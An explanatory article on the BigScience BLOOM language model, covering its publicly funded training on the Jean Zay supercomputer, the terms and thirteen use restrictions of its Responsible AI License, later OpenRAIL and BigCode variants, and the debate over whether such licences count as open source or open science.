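# BLOOM, the Jean Zay supercomputer and the Responsible AI License

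## How did a French public computing grant produce BLOOM?

BLOOM is a large language model, a program that generates and analyses text. A research collaboration named BigScience trained it in France in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French state supplied. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that runs a website where developers share models, coordinated the work. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download the finished model free of charge, but only under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which grants rights on condition that the user avoids a list of forbidden uses. Other models have long since overtaken BLOOM, but people still argue over whether a publicly funded model should carry such a licence.

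A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it estimates how likely every possible next token is. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these estimates:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During training, the computer compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token a little more likely. The learned parameter values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its makers, and can alter it by training it further. BLOOM's weights fill a 329-gigabyte file, according to BigScience's training page (2022).

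In 2021 few groups outside large companies could produce a large language model, because the computing cost too much. Most of the companies that could afford it did not release their models. Most large models also learned mainly from English text, since the people who might have wanted other languages included had no part in building them. Le Scao and colleagues counted only one non-corporate group outside China, EleutherAI, that was developing large language models before BigScience.

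### From a conversation to a consortium

The project grew out of talks in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the public body that buys France's national supercomputers and grants time on them. The state holds 49% of it, and research organisations and universities hold the rest. IDRIS, the computing centre of the French research agency CNRS, operates Jean Zay. According to BigScience's own history, researchers from Hugging Face and from French laboratories and companies soon joined the talks. In February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours of computing time.

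These French founding members then opened the project to researchers abroad. When it passed 200 participants, they organized it as a year-long research workshop. Around the kick-off in late April, the trade magazine ActuIA (2021) reported more than 250 researchers from about 100 institutions, including CNRS, Airbus, Ubisoft and Facebook. The plan at that point was a model for eight languages. The list grew because BigScience let any three participants fluent in another language propose adding it, if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the text processing themselves.

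In the end over 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, with the largest number from the United States. Registration gave access to the project's communication channels and did not oblige anyone to do anything; Le Scao and colleagues put the number who contributed directly to a released product in the hundreds. (The launch announcement, Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, gives more than 70 countries. GENCI used the figure of 38 when it looked back on the project that November.)

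Thirty working groups divided up the work, from data collection and engineering to ethics and law. Hugging Face coordinated them, and IDRIS, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia lent experts for the training, according to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022). A GENCI grant covers computing hours and storage but not wages, so the participants and their employers had to supply the labour. BigDATAwire's *BLOOM Large Language Model Breaks Down the Walled Garden* (2022) called the participants volunteers. They were volunteers as far as BigScience was concerned, but some, such as the CNRS researchers, drew public salaries, so France contributed more than the grant.

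### The training run

Training ran from 11 March to 6 July 2022. It used 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, in 48 nodes of eight. One copy of BLOOM took up 48 GPUs, so eight copies could train in parallel on different slices of the text and synchronise after every step. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week. The engineers lost little time to these failures because they kept four more nodes in reserve and saved the model's state every three hours.

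BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The training corpus, ROOTS, contains only about 341 billion tokens. During the run, new research revised the estimates of how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, so BigScience trained BLOOM for another 25 billion tokens on text it had already seen.

Le Scao and colleagues report that the run consumed 1,082,990 "compute hours". The unit is easy to check:

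$$384\ \text{GPUs}\times 117\ \text{days}\times 24\ \text{hours}=1{,}078{,}272\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

The two figures agree to within half a percent, so a compute hour here is one GPU working for one hour, and the total excludes the reserve nodes. A single A100 would have needed about 124 years to do the same work. The total is also close to the budget of one million A100-hours for which Le Scao, Wang and colleagues chose the model's design in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022).

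The grant was almost certainly in GPU-hours, although the sources don't settle the unit. BigScience's history gives only "5 million hours", and BigDATAwire wrote "CPU-hours", meaning hours on ordinary processors. ActuIA described the 5 million hours as a quarter of the machine's capacity, which fits GPU-hours much better. In 2021 Jean Zay had 2,712 GPUs of an older type, the V100, which could deliver nearly 24 million GPU-hours in a year. Five million is 21% of that. The machine's 86,648 ordinary processor cores could deliver some 760 million hours, of which 5 million is less than 1%. Slides by GENCI's head, Lavocat (2022), also mention AI projects of "several million" GPU-hours, without naming them.

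If so, the final run used about 22% of the grant, counting each A100-hour as one hour. The share would be 43% at the rate given in IP Paris' *GENCI national clusters*, a recent user guide, which says GENCI counts an hour on an A100 as two hours on a V100. Whether GENCI already applied that rate to BigScience is unknown. Either way, much of the grant was left for other work. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from all BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. So when GENCI and CNRS announced in July 2022 that training BLOOM had taken the equivalent of 5 million hours, they were probably giving the size of the whole grant. Hugging Face estimated the grant's value at €3 million, or 60 cents an hour.

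BigScience also got the newest part of the machine to itself. Lavallée, who directs IDRIS, wrote in GENCI's *Annual Report 2021* that AI projects had saturated Jean Zay and that large ones such as BigScience were adding to the pressure. The research ministry granted an extension of 52 nodes with eight A100s each, or 416 GPUs. BigScience's 48 working nodes and four spares also come to 52. GENCI scheduled the extension for BigScience from February 2022 and for all users from May. But the run lasted until July, and if BigScience kept its spares to the end, other users can't have had much use of the new nodes before then.

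Besides being faster, the new chips solved a problem with training. BigScience had tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on the V100s, but the training broke down beyond repair, probably because the number format it used could not hold very large values. The A100 supports a format with a far wider range, and the problem went away. The grant application dates from February 2021, a year before the extension, so BLOOM depended on both the grant and a later public hardware purchase.

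### What GENCI asked in return

GENCI provides computing time for free, and both companies and universities can apply. According to GENCI's summary of the condition for 2021, the work "must be submitted for publication" at the end of the allocation. Renaud Vedel, who then coordinated France's AI strategy, described the condition slightly more broadly in ActuIA, saying that access was for researchers, including start-ups, "who publish according to the rules of open science".

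The fuller rules that GENCI issued in May 2023 give an idea of what this means in practice. Grant-holders must publish their results, file an activity report that lists their publications, and thank GENCI in a prescribed sentence. Firms qualify if they do research in France and publish what they find. The term "open science" seems to add little to these requirements, since Veynante (2025), in a CNRS slide deck, lists an open-science obligation among the terms of free GENCI hours and explains it only as "publications".

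Neither the 2021 summary nor the 2023 list of obligations requires a grant-holder to release a model, its weights or its code, and neither mentions licences. No separate condition of that kind from 2021–2022 is known. Under these terms, BigScience could have met its duty to GENCI by publishing its papers, without releasing the weights. It released them because public release had been the goal of the collaboration from the start. However, the 2023 rules also require grant-holders to use their computing hours for the objectives in their application. If a similar rule applied in 2021 and BigScience's application promised a public model, BigScience may have been obliged to release one, though it could still have chosen the licence.

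French officials nonetheless described BLOOM as a public investment in openness. Vedel credited GENCI with showing its "power of attraction in the service of open science". CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the joint announcement of July 2022, quotes GENCI's chief executive, Philippe Lavocat, calling BigScience "a world first" and the head of CNRS, Antoine Petit, praising a "unique public-private partnership". Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, expected an open-access model to let "all players in innovation" develop new applications. Sylvie Retailleau, the research minister, was proud that France was hosting the project but wanted a thorough assessment of such models' energy use before anyone scaled them up. The announcement also mentions, with evident approval, that the licence prohibits malicious uses, and nobody quoted in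 it treats that as a limit on openness.

### What BigScience released

BigScience released the BLOOM model under the Responsible AI License and the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that permits use for any purpose. Le Scao and colleagues make this distinction in their section on licensing, but their abstract puts "our models and code" together under the Responsible AI License.

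| Part | Terms | What an outsider could get in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in six sizes from 559 million to 176 billion parameters | BLOOM licence: free of charge, with 13 use restrictions | Everything |
| Source code | Apache 2.0 | Everything |
| ROOTS training corpus, 1.61 terabytes | Outside the BLOOM licence; terms vary by source | 223 of 498 components directly |
| Architecture, list of data sources, training log | Public documentation | Everything |

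The corpus is the least complete part of the release. BigScience withheld 275 of the 498 components because of their licences, privacy risks or agreements with the organisations that held the text. For some sources, such as articles from *Le Monde*, it had sought permission to use the text specifically within BigScience. It invited researchers who needed the full corpus to apply through a form. Components differ enormously in size, so the count does not show how much text was withheld. Still, an outsider with a supercomputer and all of BigScience's code could not simply have downloaded the data and repeated the training run.

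Nvidia, which makes the chips in Jean Zay's GPU nodes, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the coordinator of the BLOOM project, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* and promised that Hugging Face's platform, which by then hosted more than 3 million models, would stay open to every model builder. The sale has not closed; as of 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported no change to the target date.

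## What does the BLOOM licence allow and forbid?

BigScience wanted researchers outside the project to be able to study BLOOM, so it had to give them the weights. It also expected some people to misuse the weights. Its first idea was a non-commercial licence. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, BigScience dropped this idea because participants could not define what counted as commercial, and because whether a use made money was often a poor guide to whether it did harm. For example, a non-commercial licence would have allowed an unpaid troll to harass people while stopping a company from selling a translation tool.

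BigScience instead took up an idea promoted by the RAIL Initiative. According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the group formed in 2019 to get restrictions on use into AI licences, and wrote its first ones for source code and finished software. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for such licences on the grounds that companies' ethical guidelines bind nobody and legislation takes years. Some developers had withheld their models because they worried about harmful uses, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of GPT-2. A licence would let developers share their models and still forbid those uses. Contractor and colleagues expected many companies to comply without a lawsuit, since company lawyers check licence terms anyway, but warned that a licensor must be prepared to go to court.

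Contractor and colleagues also wanted the restrictions to be specific. The licence of JSON, a widely used data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and almost anyone can believe they comply. They suggested basing restrictions on a system's known weaknesses. For a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States, their sample clause forbids forecasts for anywhere else.

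The BLOOM licence is a compromise between open access and control over misuse. Companies may use the model and sell products based on it, which a non-commercial licence would have prevented. In exchange, everyone, including the researchers for whom BigScience built the model, has to accept a list of forbidden uses.

### The permissions

The licence, dated 19 May 2022, is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience" (BigScience, 2022). Paragraph 2 gives the user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, sublicense and distribute the model and its derivatives. Paragraph 3 adds a licence to any patents the contributors hold that their work on the model would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that BLOOM infringes a patent loses this patent licence.

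Both grants are "subject to" the other terms. But BigScience called the copyright licence irrevocable and included no clause that ends it when a user breaks a use restriction. So it is unclear whether a violator loses the right to use BLOOM or has only broken a promise.

The restrictions also cover "Derivatives of the Model". BigScience defined these to include versions of BLOOM that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on their own data. They also include any other model made by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, internal activations or output so that the new model performs similarly. Such a model may contain none of BLOOM's weights. The definition mentions distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and training on text that BLOOM has generated.

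### Passing the model on

"Distribution" includes offering the model as an online service, even if customers never receive a copy. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must meet four conditions in paragraph 4:

- put the use restrictions into any legal agreement that governs the model, as an enforceable provision, and notify later users of them;
- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- mark any files they have changed;
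- keep the existing copyright, patent and trademark notices.

Distributors must pass on the licence's use restrictions but may otherwise choose their own terms. For example, a company may charge for its modified BLOOM and keep the new weights secret. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares the arrangement to copyleft, the rule in some open source licences that modified versions must carry the same licence. BLOOM's requirement is narrower because it covers only the use restrictions.

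Paragraph 5 adds that distributors "shall require" all their users to comply with the restrictions. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined these two paragraphs in a later licence that repeats them word for word. He points out that a distributor must make the restrictions enforceable but has no stated duty to enforce them, and the text does not specify who could enforce them. "Require" might mean putting a rule in a contract, warning violators or suing them, and Mitchell thinks he could argue either side. He would have written that users must *agree* to comply, because lawyers recognise that word as the sign of a contract.

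Under paragraph 6, BigScience claims no rights in the text that users generate, "except as set forth herein". Users are accountable for that text and may not use it in a way that breaks the licence. The exception matters for anyone who trains another model on the text, because that model may be a derivative of BLOOM.

Paragraph 7 reserves BigScience's right to restrict misuse remotely, update the model electronically and modify its output. In practice, BigScience could do these things only where it controlled the service people used to access the model. BigCode, a later project, kept the remote-restriction clause for its own model but acknowledges that the model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction and that a licensor can only revoke access to a hosted version.

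The same paragraph obliges users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience was thinking of a dangerous fault that a new version would fix. But the clause isn't limited to such faults, and some developers read it as a duty to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse.

### The thirteen restrictions

Jernite and colleagues say that BigScience drew the restrictions from BLOOM's model card (a document describing the model's intended uses and limitations), participants' opinions, scientific evidence and proposed laws, including the EU's draft AI Act. Le Scao and colleagues name the model card and BigScience's ethical charter as sources. Neither account traces individual restrictions to a source, so the last column of this table gives the closest match in wording or subject.

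| Kind | No. | Forbidden use | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegality | 1 | Anything that breaks an applicable law | None |
| Harm to persons | 2 | Exploiting or harming minors, or attempting to | Model card (general rule against malicious use) |
| | 4 | Producing or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone | Model card (privacy risks) |
| | 6 | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Model card |
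| | 10 | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort a member's behaviour in a harmful way | Draft AI Act, Article 5 |
| Deception | 3 | Producing or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others | Model card (disinformation) |
| | 5 | Producing or spreading text without a clear notice that a machine generated it | Model card, which cites the licence |
| | 7 | Impersonating others | Model card (impersonation without consent) |
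| Automated decisions | 8 | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations | Model card (critical decisions) |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality | Draft AI Act, Article 5 (social scoring) |
| | 11 | Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Ethical charter (non-discrimination) |
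| Medicine | 12 | Giving medical advice and interpreting medical results | Model card (biomedical uses) |
| Justice and policing | 13 | Producing or spreading information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes | Draft AI Act, Annex III; model card (legal uses) |

Restriction 10 borrows most visibly from the draft AI Act, following its ban on exploiting vulnerable groups almost word for word. In other places, BigScience went further than the draft. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schaake, 2021) summarises the draft as banning social scoring that might lead to "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment, while restriction 9 bans social scoring without that qualification. Annex III of the draft listed policing, migration and justice among the high-risk fields, in which developers could still offer AI systems if they tested and monitored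 them. Restriction 13 bans the use of BLOOM in those fields whether or not anyone has tested it.

In other places the licence is narrower than the model card. In the card, BigScience (2022) also advises against spam, surveillance without consent, uses in finance and politics, and scoring people for jobs or credit, none of which the licence mentions by name. A bank that used BLOOM to help score loan applicants would be ignoring the model card, but it would break the licence only if it violated another restriction, such as those on discrimination or automated decisions.

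The ethical charter contributed little detail. It commits BigScience to inclusivity, openness and responsibility, and to releasing its results openly while "taking into account the risks". It refers readers to the licence and the model card for guidance on particular uses.

Restrictions 5, 12 and 13 apply whether or not anyone intends or suffers harm, so they also cover useful work. A charity that used BLOOM to translate a refugee's statement for an asylum hearing would be producing information for an asylum process. Read literally, restriction 5 covers even a private draft, since it applies "in any context". yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* includes an objection to restriction 5 from a researcher who uses language models to hide messages from censors.

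### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes BLOOM to summarise patient notes for its doctors. The licence expressly permits fine-tuning. While the model stays inside the group, the rules on distribution probably don't apply, because the licence defines third parties as people and organisations not under common control with the group. The group must still require its doctors to respect the restrictions and label the summaries as machine-generated. If it breaks health-privacy law, it also breaks restriction 1.

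It is harder to say whether restriction 12 rules out the whole project. A program that only shortens a doctor's note gives no medical advice, but one that adds that a potassium reading is dangerously high has interpreted a medical result. The licence makes no exception for output that a doctor checks. The model card doesn't settle the question, because it lists summarisation as an intended use but puts biomedical uses and "creating reliable summaries" out of scope.

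Restriction 4 is also a problem, because a psychiatric diagnosis is personal information that somebody could use to harm the patient, and the clause applies regardless of the hospital's intent. The group could request an exception. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains the next version of the licence, recommends this to anyone whose use is forbidden but harmless. But BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", and the licence names nobody who can decide for them.

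Now the group passes its model to a start-up, which sells access to it online. Both the group and the start-up are distributing a derivative. The start-up may set its own price and keep the weights private, but it must write the restrictions into its customers' contracts and notify customers of them. The RAIL Initiative reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a commercial chatbot. The start-up must also give a copy of the licence to "recipients of the Model", but it is less clear whether these include customers who receive only summaries. It must forbid a clinic from showing the summaries to patients as medical advice, but it may not have to look for violations or act on them.

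A third firm buys summaries from the start-up and uses them to train its own small model. If the firm wants the small model to summarise notes as the larger one does, it has probably made a derivative. All thirteen restrictions then apply, and the firm must pass them on to its customers. If it instead uses the summaries to train a program that sorts letters by hospital department, it can argue that the program isn't a derivative because it isn't meant to perform similarly to BLOOM. It could also argue that the definition of a derivative covers output "of the Model", whereas these summaries came from a modified version, but this argument is weaker because derivatives also include "works based on the Model".

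### How later licences changed the text

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute it. The licence allowed this, but the name "RAIL" did not make it obvious, and Meta had released models under similar licences for research only. The RAIL Initiative therefore introduced the name "OpenRAIL" for licences that allow free access, reuse and redistribution, except for the prohibited uses they list. An added "M" means that the restrictions apply to a model.

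On 18 August 2022 BigScience (2022) published BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a version of the BLOOM licence that anyone could apply to any machine-learning model. Most of the text stayed the same, but the ban on impersonation now covered only impersonation without consent, with deepfakes as an example.

Four days later, CompVis released the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It has eleven restrictions, because CompVis left out the bans on impersonation and on unlabelled machine-generated content, although Stable Diffusion can make realistic pictures of real people. The licence still forbids users to defame anyone or spread false content in order to harm others, but it doesn't require a label or the subject's consent for a harmless fake photograph. Another successor, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty to try to use the latest version.

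BigCode, a project run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made larger changes for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. It had the new licence ready by 4 May 2023, according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*. The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) explains that companies' lawyers had struggled to interpret the restrictions in the earlier text and to match them with clauses in existing contracts, some of which they might have had to rewrite. BigCode tested draft clauses against real commercial contracts, then allowed distributors to replace the exact wording with "a similar set of restrictions" that serves the same purpose.

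BigCode also made parts of the licence stricter. The copyright and patent licences are now expressly conditional on compliance with the restrictions, and they are no longer irrevocable. Distributors must pass on the model's documentation and describe their own changes to a similar standard. A model trained on StarCoder's output now counts as a modification whether or not its maker intended it to perform similarly, so the third firm's letter-sorting program would now be covered.

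BigCode added a ban on producing malware, for a total of fourteen restrictions, but it narrowed ten of BLOOM's thirteen. These are some of the changes:

| Subject | BLOOM licence (2022) | BigCode licence (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Bans medical advice and interpretation of results | Bans them only if they are meant to replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment |
| Machine-generated text | Requires a notice in any context | Requires a notice in any public context |
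| Discrimination | Bans uses that are intended to discriminate or have that effect | Bans only uses intended to discriminate |
| Personal information | Bans information that can be used to harm someone | Bans it only if the purpose is to harm |
| Justice and policing | Bans producing information for these processes | Bans only fully automated decisions in them |

Under BigCode's wording, the hospital group could be fairly confident that its project was allowed. The summaries would support the doctors without replacing them, and internal notes would need no label. The charity could translate the refugee's statement.

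The change on discrimination leaves some harmful uses unrestricted. Suppose the summariser regularly left out women's reports of pain, although nobody had designed it to. The BLOOM licence would forbid that use because of its effect. BigCode's restriction would apply only if someone intended to discriminate, which is much harder to prove from outside. However, BigCode's licence didn't replace BLOOM's. BLOOM's model card still lists the original RAIL License v1.0, so users remain under the broader restrictions of May 2022.

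## Does a licence with use restrictions honour open science?

BigScience described BLOOM as "open-access" in its paper, and the French announcement of July 2022 used the term "open-science". Critics of the licence usually judge BLOOM as open source instead. BLOOM is open access but plainly not open source. How far it counts as open science depends more on the missing training data than on the licence.

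### Three standards of openness

An open source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition, rejects any licence that bars use in a particular field, such as medicine or policing. The older free software movement has much the same rule. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman, the movement's founder, calls the freedom to run a program for any purpose "freedom 0" and puts it ahead of the freedoms to study, share and modify the program.

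A ban on medical advice takes away part of freedom 0. For this reason, *‘Ethical Source’*, a chapter in The Turing Way's handbook on reproducible research, places licences that forbid unethical uses outside both definitions, although they mostly grant the same other freedoms as ordinary open source licences. Supporters of RAIL don't dispute this. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), two of whom had helped to propose such licences, call the contradiction "obvious" in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*.

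In 2024 OSI published a separate definition for AI. According to McDuff and colleagues, it keeps the same freedoms and also requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and evaluation, and, where possible, the training data, with allowances for data they can't release, such as personal information. OSI uses the term "open weights" for models released without restrictions but possibly without code or data.

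In academic publishing, open access means that anyone can read a paper online without paying. Open science is a looser term for research that others can check, repeat and build on.

| Standard | BLOOM's standing |
|---|---|
| Free software and open source | Fails, because the licence forbids thirteen kinds of use |
| OSI's open source AI (2024) | Fails on the licence; might pass on the rest |
| OSI's open weights | Fails on the licence |
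| Open access | Passes |
| Open science: checking | Passes, except for a few kinds of experiment |
| Open science: repeating | Passes in part, because BigScience withheld over half of the corpus's components |
| Open science: building on the work | Passes, but derivatives must keep the restrictions |

If BigScience had released the weights under Apache 2.0, BLOOM might have met OSI's 2024 definition, but it would have failed the stricter test of Stallman's Free Software Foundation (FSF). A post on OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, quotes the FSF as accepting that developers may have good moral reasons to withhold training data, such as medical records. The FSF would still call such a system nonfree, though using it "could be ethically excusable".

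The licence makes it harder for researchers to combine BLOOM with other work. Anyone who trains a similar model on BLOOM's output, for example, probably can't release it under a licence that permits every use. The Allen Institute for AI had this kind of problem with its dataset Dolma, which it first released under a licence with use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues report that switching Dolma to an open licence enabled the institute to release OLMo, the models trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

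### The case for the restrictions

The first argument for use restrictions, made by Contractor and colleagues, is that they let developers who worry about misuse release models they would otherwise withhold. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, add that many researchers can't afford to have a custom agreement written. Without a ready-made licence, they would have to release their models without restrictions or not release them at all.

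McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had adopted these licences. The developers said they wanted to share their models but worried about how people would use them. This explains their motives but doesn't show that they would otherwise have kept their models private. McDuff and colleagues did not interview developers who had chosen differently.

For BLOOM, the argument is weaker than it looks, because BigScience had planned a public release from the start and withholding the model was never the obvious alternative. Other developers also found options in between. Meta released its OPT language model for research only, and Microsoft releases its Phi models under open source licences with written guidance on risky uses. BigScience already had a detailed model card, so it could have done what Microsoft did, though the participants might not have agreed. yjernite, writing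 for BigScience, says the licence came out of several conversations about combining openness and transparency with responsibility.

The second argument is that responsibility is as important as openness, so a release that ignores responsibility isn't a better release. This argument doesn't depend on what BigScience would otherwise have done. Alek Tarkowski, strategy director of the think tank Open Future, defends a version of it. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, Tarkowski points to photographs that people had shared under open licences and that others then put into datasets for training face recognition. The licences worked as intended, but the result was a use that Tarkowski considers unethical.

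For Tarkowski, the key question is therefore whether the definitions of openness should change so that responsible licensing becomes "a flavor of open", rather than whether RAIL is "really" open. He also sees it as a weakness of the new licences that their creators paid more attention to enforcing good behaviour than to openness, which they more or less took for granted.

Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face argues in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023) that a licence can also do some good even if nobody sues. Developers know roughly what the common software licences require, and most comply without studying the legal text. He hopes that use restrictions will become community norms in the same way. This is a reasonable hope, but his examples are simple norms, such as keeping a copyright notice or sharing improvements. A restriction such as "Do not produce information for an asylum process" is much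 harder to follow by habit.

### Objections and replies

If the definition changed to allow use restrictions, people would no longer know that every use of a program is allowed just from seeing that it is open source. They would have to read a list of restrictions. Stallman expects that every developer would then add different ones, because people disagree about ethics. One might ban use in meat processing, another use by the military. An operating system contains hundreds of components, so its users would have to check hundreds of licences before each task.

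Supporters of RAIL reply that developers can standardise the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences, sorted them into 22 kinds, and proposed a tool that would build licences from a shared list of clauses. The tool went online in March 2024 with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. By May 2025 people had used it to write 308 licences, and about half of them had customised the clauses. A shared list makes each licence easier to read, but it does little to solve the problem that worries Stallman, which is that someone who combines several components has to work out which restrictions apply to the whole. McDuff and colleagues think that the stricter set will usually apply, and that a component under the GPL, a common copyleft licence, may rule out an OpenRAIL altogether.

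Stallman also considers use restrictions either redundant or useless. Fraud is a crime whether or not a licence forbids it. A state that wants to torture people will ignore a licence, and its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. Both points apply to BLOOM. Restriction 1 forbids what the law already forbids, and restriction 13 is aimed largely at the state's own courts, police and immigration authorities.

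McDuff and colleagues repeat the reply that legislation is slow, and add that general laws can't easily account for one model's weaknesses, such as a translation system's high error rate. The argument about slow legislation was stronger in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was a draft, than it is now that the Act is in force. The argument about specific weaknesses fits BLOOM imperfectly, because most of the licence's thirteen restrictions would suit any language model.

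In April 2026 the FSF criticised RAIL by name. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reproduces its main argument, that these licences don't require developers to release the training data, settings, model or source code. A company could therefore call its licence responsible while users had no way to study or control the system. This is a fair complaint about RAIL as a label, but BigScience released its weights and code, along with part of the data. Apache 2.0 wouldn't have required these releases either. The FSF proposes strong copyleft instead.

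The FSF also argues that a restriction on using a program keeps people from using it for the common good. This does apply to BLOOM, as with the charity that wants to translate a refugee's statement.

Leigh Dodds is less hostile to the idea. Dodds's *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* agrees that licences matter and that standard terms would help, but calls them "at best, a sticking plaster". Several of the reasons concern enforcement. The others would hold even if enforcement were perfect:

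- People may discover a harmful use after the release, and a new licence won't bind those who already have the model under the old one. BLOOM's copyright licence is irrevocable, so BigScience has exactly this problem.
- Badly worded restrictions can discourage useful work.
- Taking away permission does nothing for people whom the misuse has already harmed.
- Researchers may not be free to choose a licence, because funders and journals push for standard open ones, or because the university owns the work. BigScience was free to choose, since GENCI's known conditions didn't mention licences.

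Dodds would regulate powerful models somewhat like medicines and pesticides, and have developers test them with users in controlled settings before wider release. Supporters of RAIL can accept much of this, because they also think regulation works better in the long term. But controlled testing would have kept BLOOM from most researchers for longer than the licence did, so it would limit open science more than a list of forbidden uses does.

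Some people think the argument gives licences too much weight. On OSI's forum, one contributor to *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* accepted that BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, shouldn't count as open source, but argued that data and code matter more than the terms on the weights. The French company Mistral had released weights under Apache 2.0 without the data or code behind them. Users could do whatever they liked with the model but had little way to study how Mistral had made it. BigScience, by contrast, had documented nearly everything, so anyone with enough computing power could train their own model and have every freedom with it.

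That last claim goes too far, because without the withheld text an outsider would end up with a different model. The comparison with Mistral still seems right. A researcher who wants to know why BLOOM handles a certain language badly can look up what went into the corpus, and Mistral's more permissive licence doesn't help answer such questions. The lawyer Michael Weinberg reaches a similar conclusion from experience with open hardware. According to Open Future's *Mike Weinberg on open licensing* (2024), he thinks that a licence is a good test of openness only when the licensed thing is discrete and the licences are mature, and that AI models meet neither condition.

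### The steganography objection

The researcher who objected to restriction 5, which requires a notice on machine-generated text, told BigScience that it threatened the entire field of linguistic steganography. In this field, a sender hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text so that a censor doesn't suspect it is there. A language model helps by listing natural ways to continue a sentence. If "big" and "large" fit equally well, the sender can let "big" stand for 0 and "large" for 1, and encode the rest of the message in later word choices.

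In the discussion that yjernite opened, the researcher, posting as murawaki, wrote that the technique inherently works without a notice. The researcher added that existing systems were only demonstrations but could become useful against censorship, and that the clause could endanger the field if many licences adopted it.

The conflict may not be total. The notice would reveal that a machine wrote the text, not that the text contains a message, and a laboratory could label its samples when it publishes them. For a dissident, however, a label would show the censor which texts to inspect. BigScience thanked the researcher in the discussion and promised to raise the matter with other members, but the clause still applies to BLOOM. BigCode's later wording requires a notice only in public contexts, so it would permit private experiments and messages without one, but not an unlabelled post on a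 public website.

This is a small field, but the same clause also applies to more common experiments. For example, a psychologist testing whether readers can tell BLOOM's text from a person's has to show them some of BLOOM's text without a label.

### What developers chose

For a while RAIL spread quickly on Hugging Face. McDuff and colleagues counted the licences of model repositories there, and in 2025 a partly different team repeated the exercise:

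| Date | Repositories under RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| May 2025 | about 79,000 (calculated) | 12.1% |

The 2025 study gives its share as 12.1% "of models", against 61.5% for open source licences. These must be shares of the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million models would be more than 650,000.

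The two studies also seem to count different things. The 2024 study listed 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately, although that licence also restricts uses. The 2025 study states that it makes no distinction between RAIL and other licences with use restrictions. Adding Llama 2 raises the 2024 figure to 26%, so on this broader definition the share fell by more than half. If the 2025 study in fact used the narrower definition, the share fell by about half. The number of models nearly doubled, so the "increasing adoption" that McDuff and colleagues describe is true of the number but not of the share.

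Not all of the share RAIL lost went to open source. Apache and MIT, the two most popular open source licences, together already had 55.6% in January 2024, so open source as a whole gained at most six points while RAIL lost at least twelve.

Many of the 41,700 repositories probably carried a RAIL because their makers had no choice, so these figures don't show how many developers support use restrictions. Text-to-image models were the most common type under RAIL in 2024 because of Stable Diffusion, and anyone who modifies Stable Diffusion has to pass on its restrictions. RAIL also ranked only fourth by downloads that year, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

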